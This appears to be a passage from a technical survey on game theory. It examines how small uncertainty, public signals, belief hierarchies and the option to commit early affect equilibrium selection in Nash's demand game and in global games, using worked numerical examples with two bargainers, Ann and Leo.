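The top row runs against the general result. Andersson and colleagues correctly remark that Ann gets less than half at this level of doubt, but Leo gets even less. When Ann's doubt is very wide, asking for a little more hardly changes her chance of a deal, so she has little reason not to ask. The doubts must be small enough for the margin to reach the part of the tail where Leo sees almost no risk and Ann still sees some. The less uncertain player therefore gets more when doubts are small, but this rule can fail when they are large.

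When both players' uncertainty is small, the outcome is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If Ann's standard deviation is 0.011 and Leo's is 0.01, she claims 0.38 and he claims 0.60. For log-concave beliefs of the same shape, any difference in spread gives the less uncertain player everything in the limit as uncertainty shrinks to zero, because the ratio of the wider tail to the narrower one grows without bound. If the difference is very slight, uncertainty has to be extremely small before the split gets close to this limit.

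Ann keeps retreating because she wants a larger margin than Leo does. Whenever she leaves a margin that satisfies her, he claims part of it, so she lowers her claim again. She stops only when her claim is so small that she has little left to lose. Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026), in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, describe a similar retreat in a game without probabilities. Two players divide a resource, and each wants to leave a certain reserve unused and to receive at least a certain minimum. If the reserves differ and the minimums are modest, the game has no ordinary equilibrium, because the player who wants the smaller reserve can always claim more. When the players can violate these requirements but face a steeply rising penalty, the player who wants the smaller reserve gets 0.6 in the paper's example, and the other gets only the minimum of 0.3.

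Fatter tails make the result less extreme. Suppose the probability of a surprise is inversely proportional to the square of its size, which log-concavity rules out. If Ann's doubts are three times as wide as Leo's, the same formula gives her a ninth of what he gets, so she ends up with 0.1 and he ends up with 0.9.

### A belief for every division

Two players with equally wide uncertainty can also end up with very different shares. Andersson and colleagues prove this with an example that uses the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Statisticians use it to model extremes such as the highest flood in a year. Its cumulative probability is F(z) = exp(−e^(−z)), where z counts scale units from the peak, so f/F is proportional to e^(−z). Shifting the curve upwards by c units therefore multiplies the rate f/F by e^c at every point.

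For Ann to get 0.3 and Leo 0.7, her rate has to be 7/3 times his. Their doubts have the same width, so Ann's belief about Leo must be ln(7/3), or about 0.85, scale units higher than his belief about her. If one unit is 0.01 of the surplus, this shift is less than one hundredth of the surplus. Ann then claims 0.287 and Leo claims 0.671, which leaves about 4 per cent of the surplus unclaimed. Ann puts the probability that the deal fails at 3.4 per cent, and Leo puts it at 1.5 per cent. If one unit is 0.0001, the shift is too small for anyone to notice, but the shares are still close to 0.3 and 0.7.

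(The working paper prints both of the ratios in this proof upside down, but its conclusions are correct. In its other example, Ann's belief has a scale of 1 and Leo's a scale of 2, and Ann gets the whole surplus.)

Here Ann is more pessimistic than Leo, because she gives a higher probability to the other side overshooting, but she isn't more uncertain in any ordinary sense. Whichever player gives this a higher probability gets less, and a wider spread is only one reason to do so. Leo therefore gains if Ann thinks he might make an unusually high claim, even if he never makes one, but he gains nothing if she only thinks he might make an unusually low one.

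One can reach any division of the surplus by choosing the shift. Andersson and colleagues conclude that a pair of claims is robust if and only if it uses up the whole surplus, and that no pair is strictly robust. This restores the original multiplicity, except that uncertainty about the other player's claim eliminates the equilibrium in which both players claim everything.

The criterion works better in another game from the same working paper, in which identical firms set prices simultaneously and the firm with the lowest price must serve all the customers at rising marginal cost. With demand of 1 − p and a cost of 0.2 times the square of the quantity, two firms have an equilibrium at every common price from 1/11 to 3/13. A firm that is unsure of its rival's price assigns probability zero to an exact tie, so it expects to serve either the whole market or nobody. Serving the whole market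 makes a loss at prices below 1/6 and a profit at prices above 1/6, where each firm therefore wants to undercut the other. Only the equilibrium at 1/6 survives, and it does so for every belief in the class.

The payoffs alone determine that price. In the demand game, the payoffs alone don't determine a division, because at each one both players have something to gain by asking for more and something to lose if the deal fails. How they weigh the gain against the loss depends on what they believe.

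The 2018 article by Andersson and colleagues presents the result in terms of bargaining weights. Equal uncertainty leads to the Nash solution and unequal uncertainty to an asymmetric one. The weight comes from the tail ratio, so the beliefs in the Gumbel example give Ann a weight of 0.3. Risk aversion also affects her share. If her utility from a share x is √x, the solution maximises x^0.15 (1 − x)^0.7 and she gets only about 0.18. Every possible weight comes from some pair of beliefs, so this version of the result also predicts nothing until someone measures the beliefs.

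### The same smoothing with two exponents

Duman and Trockel reach a similar conclusion by changing Nash's own argument. If h stands for Nash's smoothing function, Ann's expected payoff in his game is xh and Leo's is yh. Duman and Trockel choose a number α between 0 and 1 and make the payoffs

x h^(1/(2α)) for Ann and y h^(1/(2(1−α))) for Leo.

With α = 1/2, both exponents are 1 and the game is Nash's. With α = 0.3, Ann's exponent is about 1.67 and Leo's is about 0.71. If h is 0.99, Ann's payoff then falls by 1.7 per cent and Leo's by 0.7 per cent.

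Raising Ann's payoff to the power 2α gives x^(2α) h and doesn't change which claim is best for her. Neither does multiplying the result by y^(2(1−α)), since she can't affect Leo's claim. Leo's payoff can be rewritten in the same way, so both players choose their claims to maximise the same expression, x^(2α) y^(2(1−α)) h. A pair of claims that maximises this expression is therefore an equilibrium. As the smoothing shrinks, that pair approaches the feasible division that maximises x^α y^(1−α), which is the asymmetric Nash solution with weight α for Ann.

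To establish that no other division passes the test for the same α, Duman and Trockel take the bell-shaped smoothing function from the last section and show that the smoothed game has only one equilibrium. With α = 0.3 and k = 0.01, Ann claims 0.303 and Leo 0.707 in that equilibrium. Every division that gives both players something is therefore the only stable one for exactly one value of α.

Duman and Trockel conclude that the equal-weight solution has no special position and differs structurally from the others only in being symmetric. In the 2024 version of their paper, they say that the result disproves Nash's claim of unique stability.

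### Whether this undermines Nash's argument

Their objection is correct as a statement about stability alone. If any small disturbance counts, the Nash solution is no more stable than neighbouring equilibria, although Nash presented the smoothed game as a way to discriminate between equilibria by "studying their relative stabilities". Duman and Trockel point out that earlier formal treatments of the game built symmetry into the disturbances, and that nobody had tested the other equilibria with disturbances that suited them.

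In his 1950 article, Nash explicitly assumes that the two bargainers are "equal in bargaining skill", and one of his four requirements is that players in identical positions get the same. The smoothed game presumably needs some counterpart of these symmetry assumptions to yield equal weights.

The lopsided smoothing may not describe any real situation. In Nash's game, h is the probability that the two claims turn out to be compatible, and Ann and Leo should agree on it if they have the same information. But at the equilibrium with α = 0.3, Ann would have to put the probability of failure at 1.6 per cent and Leo at 0.7 per cent. The ratio is about 7 to 3, as in the Gumbel example and for the same reason. The exponents represent a disagreement about the probability of failure, and Duman and Trockel don't explain where it comes from.

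The exponents can also represent different attitudes to risk. Maximising x h^(1.67) leads Ann to the same claim as maximising x^0.6 h, which is what a somewhat cautious player would do if she agreed with Leo about the odds. Leo's choices would match those of a player with utility y^1.4, who enjoys risk. On this reading, the 0.3/0.7 division is the ordinary Nash solution for those two utilities. This reading is not available if x and y are themselves utilities, as Nash intended, because utilities already include attitudes to risk.

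So the result shows that Nash's argument has an implicit premise about where the uncertainty comes from, not that his smoothing was arbitrary. He came across the same premise much later in a model of his own. *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (Nash 2008) works out this model for two players before moving on to three. Each player can vote to let the other choose the division. A player who demands d and would receive u from the other votes yes with probability A/(1 + A), where A = exp((u − d)/e) and e measures how blurred the player's reaction is. If Leo demands 0.5 and Ann would give him 0.45, he votes yes 27 per cent of the time when e is 0.05, but less than 1 per cent of the time when e is 0.01.

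Nash tested the model on a problem whose solution should have been 1/2 for each player. To his surprise, giving the players different values of e moved the outcome away from that point. He wrote that he needed equal values "if we wanted desirable results!", which does little to justify the choice. He then gave a better reason, arguing that the uncertainty would affect both players impartially if it came from vague knowledge of which agreements are feasible.

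### The premise of common noise

Nash's suggestion shows that the result in the smoothed game depends on both players facing the same probability of agreement. Whether they do depends on the source of the noise. In Carlsson's model, both players face the same total error, whoever makes the larger mistakes. In the model of Andersson and colleagues, Ann knows what she will claim, so she allows only for her uncertainty about Leo's claim, and he allows only for his uncertainty about hers. They therefore don't face a common risk. This is why errors of unequal size leave the split unchanged in Carlsson's model, while beliefs of unequal width give everything to one side in the model of Andersson and colleagues.

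A shared agreement probability does not by itself select the Nash solution. The leftover rule can still tilt the division, and so can the biased arbiter in the model of Anbarci and colleagues. The shape of the noise also matters. In the smoothed game, the logarithm of a player's payoff is the logarithm of the claim minus a penalty for infeasible claims, and a penalty that both players share corresponds to a common agreement probability. Reulke and colleagues use this to show that the Nash solution survives under every shared penalty function in their class. But if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance from the feasible set, every other efficient division survives too.

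The premise doesn't have to hold exactly. If Ann's chance of a deal falls 10 per cent faster than Leo's when either asks for more, she gets 0.476 instead of 0.5. Small differences in spread have a large effect only because they produce large differences in these rates far out in the tail.

A shared source of doubt can keep the margin out of that part of the tail. Suppose again that Ann's private doubt about Leo's claim has a standard deviation of 0.003 and his about hers has one of 0.001. With only these doubts, she gets about 0.01 of the surplus. Now suppose that both players also hold the same bell-shaped belief about the size of the surplus, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation of total uncertainty is then 0.0501 for Ann and 0.0500 for Leo, and they claim about 0.458 and 0.460. The split can therefore be nearly equal even when the players are not equally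 well informed about each other, as long as they share a doubt large enough to outweigh the difference.

Nash's case for impartiality assumes that the two sides share the same uncertainty about the surplus, but often they don't. An employer usually knows more about next year's profit than the union does. Suppose both sides have beliefs centred on the true surplus of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for the employer and 0.05 for the union, and each is certain of the other's claim. The tail-ratio formula then gives claims of about 0.25 for the union and 0.69 for the employer, even though they have the same fallback and the same attitude to risk. This calculation assumes that each side's belief is fixed and known to the other. If each side instead forms its estimate from a private signal, the other has to guess what that signal was.

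## Which information structures give a unique prediction

In a global game, each player guesses what signal the other has seen. When two players have two actions each, small private errors leave one equilibrium, whatever the distribution of the errors. But bargainers usually have more than two claims to choose from, read the same newspapers, and pick up hints about each other's estimates. Each of these differences changes the effect small errors can have.

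### More players and more actions

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner) proves a uniqueness result for games with any number of players, each with an ordered set of actions. Each player must gain more from raising their action when others' actions are higher and when the state is higher. Payoffs must change continuously with the state. The lowest action must be dominant for everyone at very low states, and the highest at very high states. As the errors in players' signals shrink, only one strategy profile survives iterated elimination of dominated strategies, apart from differences at the few signals where players switch actions. At almost every state, that profile is an equilibrium of the game in which players know the state exactly.

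The proof compares the most cautious and the boldest strategies that survive elimination from the two ends. In the investment game, suppose these have cutoffs k + δ and k. With a flat prior, Ann has the same beliefs at both cutoffs about how far Leo's signal lies from hers, so she thinks he is equally likely to invest at either one. But the project is worth δ more at the higher cutoff, so she can be indifferent at both only if δ is 0. With more actions, each strategy is a staircase of cutoffs. The proof slides one staircase along until it touches the other and makes the same comparison there. The result also holds for a smooth prior when the errors are small.

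This argument doesn't determine where the cutoff lies. Morris and Shin report several games in which the cutoff depends on the distribution of the errors, including a three-player game that Carlsson found in 1989 and a currency market in which one trader is much larger than the rest. There, the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones are better informed.

We can build an example with a set of dice. It adds a third player, Mia, to the investment game. Ann's payoff from investing is θ if Leo invests and θ − 1 if he doesn't. Leo's payoff depends in the same way on whether Mia invests, and Mia's on whether Ann does. Each player's error takes one of three equally likely values, measured in a tiny unit.

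| Player | Possible errors |
|---|---|
| Ann | −4, 1, 3 |
| Leo | −3, −1, 4 |
| Mia | −2, 0, 2 |

Every player's errors average zero. Yet Leo's error is higher than Ann's in five of the nine possible combinations, Mia's is higher than Leo's in five of nine, and Ann's is higher than Mia's in five of nine. If all three use the same cutoff k, each player at the cutoff therefore thinks there is a 5/9 chance that the relevant neighbour will invest. The expected payoff from investing is k − 1 + 5/9, so the cutoff is 4/9. If the signs of all the errors are reversed, the chance is 4/9 and the cutoff is 5/9. If all three players draw their errors from the same distribution, the cutoff is 1/2. When θ is 0.47, everyone invests in the first case and nobody does in the other two, however small the unit is. (Blurring each value slightly gives the errors the continuous density that the theorem requires,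 without changing their order.)

Two players cannot produce this effect, because the chance that Leo's error exceeds Ann's and the chance that Ann's exceeds Leo's add up to 1. In the ring of three players, Ann watches Leo but Leo doesn't watch Ann, so only one of these chances counts.

### When the distribution of the errors does not matter

Suppose instead that each of the three players cares equally about the other two. Investing then pays θ − 1 plus half a point for every other player who invests. Both chances now enter for every pair, and the cutoff is 1/2 for any errors. This game has a potential, which is a function of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. The potential is 0 if nobody invests and 3θ − 1.5 if everybody does, so when θ is above 1/2 it is highest with everyone investing.

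Frankel, Morris and Pauzner showed that the profile with the highest potential is selected under every distribution of the errors. Oyama's notes list weaker conditions that suffice. One is a "local potential", provided each player's payoff is concave in their own action. A "monotone potential" is a more general condition.

For small games, the numbers of players and actions are enough to tell whether the selection can depend on the errors. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013) completed this classification in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, and Oyama's 2024 notes still reproduce it. In the table, "no" means that the selection depends on the errors in at least one game of that size.

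| Players and actions (with complementarities) | Always independent if the game is symmetric | Always independent if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 actions each | yes | yes |
| 2 players, 3 actions each | yes | no |
| 2 players, 4 actions each | no | no |
| 2 players, 2 actions for one and any number for the other | – | yes |
| 3 players, 2 actions each | yes | no |
| 3 players, 3 actions each | no | no |

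Basteck and colleagues also showed that the selection at a given state depends only on the payoffs at that state and the distribution of the errors, not on the prior or the payoffs in other states. An economist can therefore model the players as uncertain about demand, costs or interest rates and get the same prediction, as long as the uncertainty satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Uncertainty about the size of the surplus does not satisfy them in the demand game, because it never forces the players towards one division.

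Larger games can sometimes be solved in steps. In an example by Basteck and colleagues, three lenders decide whether to refinance a firm. Refusing pays 1. An unsecured loan pays 0 if both other lenders refuse, 2/3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. In symmetric games with two actions, errors select the action that is best when those three cases are equally likely. The loan then pays 8/9 on average, so nobody lends. Suppose the firm also offers a secured loan, which pays less if the project succeeds and more if it fails. When lenders choose between refusing and the secured loan, the secured loan pays 10/9 on average, so they prefer it. When they choose between the two loans, the unsecured loan pays 14/9 on average and the secured loan 13/9, so they prefer the unsecured loan. The selected outcome is therefore unsecured lending, which the same lenders refused when it was the only loan on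 offer.

The demand game fits these results if one side has only two claims. Suppose Ann must claim 0.4 or 0.7, while Leo can claim anything up to 0.6 in small steps. Complementarities hold once Leo's claims are put in reverse order. Ann prefers 0.4 if she thinks the probability that Leo will claim 0.6 is at least 3/7, and Leo prefers 0.6 if he thinks the probability that Ann will claim 0.4 is at least 1/2. These probabilities add up to 13/14, which is less than 1, and Basteck and colleagues note that an equilibrium with this property is selected whatever the errors. The players therefore settle on 0.4/0.6, as they did when Leo had only two claims.

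If Ann has a third claim, the complementarities disappear and the theorem no longer applies. The Nash product can't serve as a potential instead. It rises whenever a change of claim benefits the player who makes it, but a potential must also match the size of the gains, because players average over what the others might do. Suppose Ann believes Leo will claim 0.3 with probability 72 per cent and 0.5 otherwise. A claim of 0.7 earns her 0.504 on average and a claim of 0.5 earns her 0.5, so she claims 0.7. But the average Nash product is higher for 0.5 (0.178) than for 0.7 (0.151). The product therefore ranks Ann's claims correctly when she knows Leo's claim, but can rank them wrongly when she doesn't.

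### Public signals

Suppose that, besides the prior and their private signals, the players see a public signal y, such as a published forecast. It equals θ plus a normal error with standard deviation τ, while the error in each private signal has standard deviation σ. The public signal is equivalent to a prior centred on y.

When Ann's best estimate of θ equals the common cutoff κ, her expected payoff from investing is κ minus the probability that Leo's estimate is lower than hers. With private signals alone, that probability is always 1/2. With a public signal y, it depends on κ. If Ann's estimate is well above y, her private signal was unusually high and Leo's was probably lower, and the reverse holds if her estimate is well below y. The probability therefore rises from 0 to 1 as κ increases past y, and any κ equal to this probability is an equilibrium cutoff.

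If the probability climbs slowly, it equals κ only once. If it climbs faster than κ does, it can equal κ three times. Morris and Shin show that there is exactly one equilibrium for every value of y if and only if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

The left side measures how steep the climb is. When the private errors are much smaller than the public one, the second factor is close to 1/2, so the condition is roughly σ² ≤ 4πτ⁴.

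If the private signals have a standard deviation of 0.1, the public signal must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.174 to guarantee a unique equilibrium. If it is 0.15 instead and the forecast is y = 0.5, the left side of the condition is 11.7, well above 2π ≈ 6.3. There are then three equilibria, in which both players invest whenever their estimate of θ is above a cutoff of about 0.07, 1/2 or about 0.93. The public signal restores almost all the original multiplicity even though it is less accurate than either private signal.

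Even where the equilibrium is unique, players respond to public news far more than its information about θ justifies. If the private signal has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the public signal 0.2, the private signal carries four times as much information about θ. For a player who cares only about θ, a rise of 0.01 in the public signal would offset a fall of 0.0025 in the private one. In the investment game, when both signals are near 1/2, it offsets a fall of almost 0.039, because when Ann sees a better public forecast, she knows that Leo has seen it too. Morris and Shin call this the publicity effect. They cite evidence that advertisers pay a premium per viewer to reach the Super Bowl's audience when they sell things that people want to buy only if others do, such as a computer system, but not when they sell batteries.

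In bargaining, a published ruling can have the same effect. When the expected court order in Ann and Leo's partnership dispute is close to zero, each gives way if about 57 per cent sure that the other will claim 0.7. Private estimates alone can't make both players more than 50 per cent confident of the same thing, more than 50 per cent confident that the other is too, and so on at every level, but a court order just published in a nearly identical case can. Either division may then be an equilibrium, and better public information gives the players less guidance about which one to choose.

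### Signals that the players create themselves

Making private signals more accurate while the public signal stays the same restores uniqueness. But public signals often draw on private ones. A market price, for example, reflects what traders privately know, so it becomes more accurate as their private signals do. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this dependence among the main criticisms of global games and credit the point to several economists, including George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning in 2006.

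Suppose a price always has three times the standard deviation of a private signal, σ. The left side of the inequality is then about 0.0065/σ². At σ = 0.1 it is 0.65 and the equilibrium is unique, but at σ = 0.01 it is 65 and several equilibria exist. Shrinking the errors, which selected a single equilibrium before, therefore leads to multiple equilibria here.

In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Kuhle and Grafenhofer, 2019), players receive noisy private information about each other's actions as well as about the payoffs. Several equilibria exist if the information about actions is precise, as it would be for an employer with a reliable source inside the union's team. The usual unique equilibrium remains if the information is poor, as it would be for an employer who hears only rumours.

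In *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015), Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues let every player send the others a noisy version of their signal. They prove that no equilibrium exists in which each player compares their best estimate of θ with a cutoff. Ann can reach the same estimate from a high signal of her own and a low report from Leo, or from a low signal and a high report. In the second case she has more reason to expect Leo to invest, so she can't decide from the estimate alone. When the setting is noisy enough, they do find an equilibrium with a more complicated threshold that uses each piece of information separately. They conjecture that no symmetric equilibrium of this kind exists at some lower levels of noise.

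Players may not know how accurate their signals are. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, studies players who judge each action by its worst case. In his opening example, a project pays 2 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Conditions are good with probability 1/2, and the project succeeds only if they are good and more than two thirds of a large group invest. If the players' signals are known to be uninformative, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone invests and one in which nobody does.

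Now suppose that each signal is correct with a probability between 1/2 and 1, but players don't know the exact value. A player with bad news fears that the signal is perfect and stays out. A player with good news fears that it is worthless, in which case half the others have received bad news and will stay out, which is enough to make the project fail. The only outcome is that nobody invests. Doubt about the quality of information can thus produce a unique prediction where information known to be poor does not. This doubt favours the action with a fixed payoff. In the demand game, the lower of two claims has a fixed payoff for both players, so the same caution might leave part of the surplus unclaimed. Ui's theorem, which concerns games with complementarities in which every player has the same safe action, doesn't settle that case.

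A model with multiple equilibria can still be useful. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, find predictions that hold in every equilibrium of such a game and that would not follow if the payoffs were common knowledge. But such predictions are not enough for a bargaining theory meant to select a single division.

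### Beliefs that select any outcome

Small private errors, errors with a public signal and errors with a price are all slight departures from common knowledge. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Weinstein and Yildiz allowed every small departure. They found that, under a few assumptions, each action that survives elimination under the original beliefs is the only survivor under some beliefs very close to them.

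Weinstein and Yildiz describe a player by a belief hierarchy, which consists of the player's beliefs about the payoffs, beliefs about the other player's beliefs about the payoffs, and so on without end. They assume that every action is strictly dominant in some conceivable state, a condition they call richness. Carlsson and van Damme assumed this too. Weinstein and Yildiz count two hierarchies as similar if the two nearly agree at every level up to some high one, whatever happens beyond it. They defend this by pointing out that a researcher can learn only finitely many levels, and that the players themselves probably have only a few levels clearly in mind. Finally, they take the players' beliefs at the time of choice as given, without asking how likely it was beforehand that players would hold them.

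The proof builds the nearby beliefs step by step. Suppose that Ann and Leo can claim 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and that we want 0.7 to be Ann's only reasonable claim. We start with an imaginary Leo who is certain that a third party will pay him a large bonus for claiming exactly 0.3, so he claims 0.3 whatever he thinks of Ann. Next comes an Ann who knows the true payoffs but is certain that she faces this Leo, so her only best claim is 0.7. The next Leo knows the true payoffs and is certain that he faces this Ann, so he claims 0.3. After fifty such steps, we have an Ann who knows the payoffs, knows that Leo knows them, and so on through dozens of levels. The belief in the bonus appears only at the far end of the chain, but 0.7 is still her only reasonable claim.

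In the same way, a chain that starts with a bonus for claiming 0.5 makes 0.5 the only claim that survives. In the demand game with finitely many claims, every claim strictly between nothing and everything is the best reply to another such claim, so nearby beliefs can select any of them. The selected claims don't have to be compatible. If Ann's chain ends with a type of Leo who claims 0.3 and Leo's ends with a type of Ann who claims 0.3, each claims 0.7 and the talks fail.

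Weinstein and Yildiz also prove that almost every hierarchy leaves a single action, in the sense that beliefs with one surviving action lie arbitrarily close to any others and still leave one action after small changes. They warn that this does not mean that beliefs with several surviving actions are improbable. Uniqueness is therefore easy to get but not very informative. A researcher who has measured fifty levels of Ann's beliefs and found several possible claims can expect that a finer measurement would single one out, but cannot know which. A prediction is therefore robust to small mistakes about beliefs only if it is true of every action that survives elimination in the original model. Very few predictions about the demand game pass this test.

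The electronic mail game from the start of the report shows how this works with an ordinary prior. There, Leo had an outside offer with probability 1/10, each message was lost with probability 1/100, and the only outcome left was 40/60. Now suppose that Ann, not Leo, has an outside offer of 0.5 with probability 1/2, and that each message is lost with probability 1/2. If she has the offer, she claims 0.7 whatever Leo does. If she doesn't, her computer starts the same exchange of messages.

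If Leo has received nothing, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Ann has the offer. Claiming 0.6 would earn him at most 0.2 on average, so he claims 0.3. If Ann has no offer and has received no confirmation, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that her message was lost and that Leo will claim 0.3. Claiming 0.7 earns her at least 0.467 on average, which is more than a sure 0.4. The same reasoning applies after every further message, so 70/30 is now the only outcome. This is the opposite of the outcome in the first version, even though after fifty messages Ann and Leo know as much about the payoffs, and about each other's knowledge of them, as they did there.

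Weinstein and Yildiz extend the result to games without a final round in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, which bears on bargaining over time.

### Whether some beliefs are more natural

The two email games differ in how often players reach such a state of knowledge. If there is no outside offer, fifty messages go out about 61 per cent of the time in the first version, and less than once in 500 trillion times in the second. Kajii and Morris's condition for robust equilibria, which appeared earlier, requires the true payoffs to be very likely before anyone learns anything. Under that condition, no such construction can force the players away from the risk-dominant division. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this but reply that many real situations have no earlier stage at which everyone agreed on the odds, as when two negotiators arrive with their beliefs already formed.

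The point about frequency also weakens another of Weinstein and Yildiz's examples, based on Morris and Shin's public signals. Let the private errors in the investment game have a standard deviation of 0.001 and the public error a standard deviation of 0.02. If both private signals are 0.3 and the public signal is 0.6, the public signal barely moves each player's estimate of θ, to 0.3007. But that shift is three quarters of a private standard deviation, enough to make each player 70 per cent sure that the other's signal is higher. Both therefore invest, although staying out is risk dominant at 0.3. The effect is real, but it requires a public signal 15 standard deviations from the truth. A typical public signal lies close to θ, and the players then almost always follow risk dominance.

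Penta (2013) objects to richness because it relaxes every common assumption about payoffs at once, and calls it an "unnecessarily demanding" test in many settings. In the demand game, realistic doubts concern fallbacks, not whether a stranger will pay Leo for claiming exactly 0.5. A better fallback can make a high claim dominant but never a middle one. If Ann and Leo can have only doubts about fallbacks, the theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz doesn't apply to their claims, but this restriction doesn't produce a unique prediction either. With three claims and doubts about the court's order, the equilibrium without the middle claim survived alongside the one that uses it.

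*Common belief foundations of global games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) traces uniqueness in global games to players' rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability they give to having a higher payoff parameter than the other player, such as a higher estimate of the project's value. The paper shows that a coordination game has a unique surviving action whenever the players are approximately certain of each other's rank beliefs, certain that they are certain, and so on.

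In the investment game, a cutoff is a point where a player's estimate of θ equals their rank belief. If rank beliefs are the same at every signal, there can be only one such point. It is 1/2 if each player always thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. If it were common certainty that each is 70 per cent sure of having the higher estimate, the cutoff would be 0.7, because each would expect the other to be more pessimistic. Public signals can undermine uniqueness because they make rank beliefs rise steeply with the signal. But good news need not raise rank beliefs. In the 2007 draft by Morris and Shin, a student who gets a high test score may conclude that she ranks high in the class, or that the test was easy and others did even better. Uniqueness holds if better news never makes players think they rank higher.

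The characterisation makes the assumption behind global games easier to judge, because we can ask whether each negotiator regards their own estimate as typical rather than whether they see a number plus a random error. Morris and Yildiz, in *Crises*, explain that when payoffs have a smooth prior and private errors vanish, players always end up with such beliefs, which is why the risk-dominant action is selected. Morris and Yang, in *Coordination and Continuous Choice*, reach a similar result for players who choose what to find out. There is one equilibrium if states that lie close together are particularly hard to tell apart, and several otherwise. Morris and a co-author also show that the selection doesn't depend on signals taking the form of the truth plus an error.

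The argument from rank beliefs is a good defence of global games as a model of certain situations, but it does not refute Weinstein and Yildiz. It requires players to be certain of each other's rank beliefs at every level of an infinite hierarchy, which measuring the first fifty levels cannot establish. It does give a reason to expect this condition to hold approximately in some settings. Two lawyers who separately estimate a court order from the same file might well each think that the other's figure is as likely to be higher as lower. They would no longer think so if a leading case had just been published, or if each believed that the other side's lawyers always give estimates that favour their own client.

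*Multiple equilibria?* (Anand and König, 2026), a recent guide to global games, draws a similar lesson for financial crises, finding that fragility depends on the structure of information and beliefs as well as on weak fundamentals. When bargainers have only two possible settlements, knowing the information structure may be enough to predict the division. It is not enough when they can choose from a full range of claims, because rank beliefs determine the outcome of coordination games, and the demand game is no longer a coordination game in the required sense once both players have a third claim.

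## Waiting, commitment and repeated offers

So far, Ann and Leo have had to name their claims at the same moment, with no chance to revise them. In real negotiations, an employer can wait to make its claim until the accounts come out, a union can lower its claim if the two sides' claims are incompatible, and either can reject an offer and make another. These options change what a player risks by asking for too much, so they may change which division small uncertainty selects, or whether it selects one at all.

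### Claiming now or waiting

Güth, Ritzberger and van Damme (2004), in *On the Nash bargaining solution with noise*, let two players share a surplus of random size. Each can commit to a claim before anyone knows the size, or wait until it becomes public. If both had to claim early, this would be the demand game with noise. With the option to wait, the game has two strict equilibria, and in each of them one player takes almost the whole surplus.

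In a simple version, Ann and Leo divide a surplus that is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A player who waits takes whatever the other's claim leaves, and if both wait, they split the surplus equally. If both have to claim early, each claims 0.488 and expects 0.484. But if Ann claims 0.488, Leo does better by waiting, because he then gets the rest, which averages 0.512.

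Waiting is Leo's best reply to any early claim by Ann. If the surplus covers both their claims, he gets at least as much by waiting. If it covers only hers, he gets the remainder instead of nothing. If Ann expects Leo to wait, she should claim nearly everything: her best claim is 0.973, which exceeds the surplus only 0.3 per cent of the time. She then expects to get 0.970 and Leo expects to get 0.027. If he claimed early instead, his best claim would earn him only about 0.015.

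The same holds with the roles reversed, and the payoffs don't determine which player will claim early. If Ann and Leo can't settle who does, they may both randomise. In that equilibrium each claims 0.973 about 95 per cent of the time, the talks fail about 89 per cent of the time, and each expects to get about 0.05.

The working paper *On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise* (2002) adds that bargainers again reach approximately the balanced division if commitments settle only who makes the first offer. To see why, suppose Ann and Leo first choose only when to speak, and each sees the other's choice before naming a claim. The table gives Ann's expected payoff, then Leo's, using the same bell curve as before.

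| | Leo speaks early | Leo speaks late |
|---|---|---|
| Ann speaks early | 0.484, 0.484 | 0.970, 0.027 |
| Ann speaks late | 0.027, 0.970 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Speaking early is now better for Ann whatever Leo does. Her claim used to stay at 0.488 if Leo waited, but now she sees that he will speak late and raises it to 0.973. Both therefore speak early and play the noisy demand game, although each would get slightly more if both waited.

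*Preemption or Wait and See*, an earlier abstract on the same problem, likewise reports that committing is the dominant choice when the uncertainty is small enough. With more uncertainty, the outcome depends on the distribution of the surplus and the players' attitudes to risk. In the example, a standard deviation of 0.4 is enough to change the result. If the other player speaks early, Leo expects 0.28 from speaking late and 0.25 from speaking early, so one player speaks early and the other late.

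### Standing firm at a cost

An early claim in these games is always binding. In Dutta's 2011 model, by contrast, players can back down from incompatible claims at a cost they learn only after claiming. Small errors in what they learn rule out breakdown if both players face the same cost or if high costs are likely enough. Breakdown is much harder to avoid in the versions Dutta analysed without these errors.

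In one of these, each player's cost is either 0 or more than the whole surplus, and both players see both costs exactly before deciding whether to retreat. Suppose each player independently has a 30 per cent chance of a high cost. A player with a high cost always stands firm, so if only one player has it, the other retreats. If both costs are 0, either player may be the one to retreat. Suppose Leo always retreats then, whatever the two players have claimed.

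Both players can then claim the entire surplus in equilibrium. Ann gets everything when Leo's cost is 0, which happens 70 per cent of the time. Leo gets everything when his cost is high and hers is 0, which happens 21 per cent of the time. In the remaining 9 per cent, both stand firm and the talks fail. Leo has no reason to claim less, because a smaller claim would not make Ann any more likely to retreat.

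The result survives even if both players always face the same cost. Ann then gets everything 70 per cent of the time and Leo never gets anything, but he can't do better, because Ann never retreats. The talks fail 30 per cent of the time. (The paper gives the probability as the square of 30 per cent here too, but players who share one cost are both stuck whenever it is high.)

When the costs are independent and a high cost has a probability below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown. Suppose that probability is 0.3 and Ann and Leo start from an equal split. If Ann claims everything instead, she gets it all 21 per cent of the time, when her cost is high and Leo's is 0. When her own cost is 0, she can still retreat to 0.5. Her expected payoff is at least 0.21 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56, more than the 0.5 she gets from the equal split.

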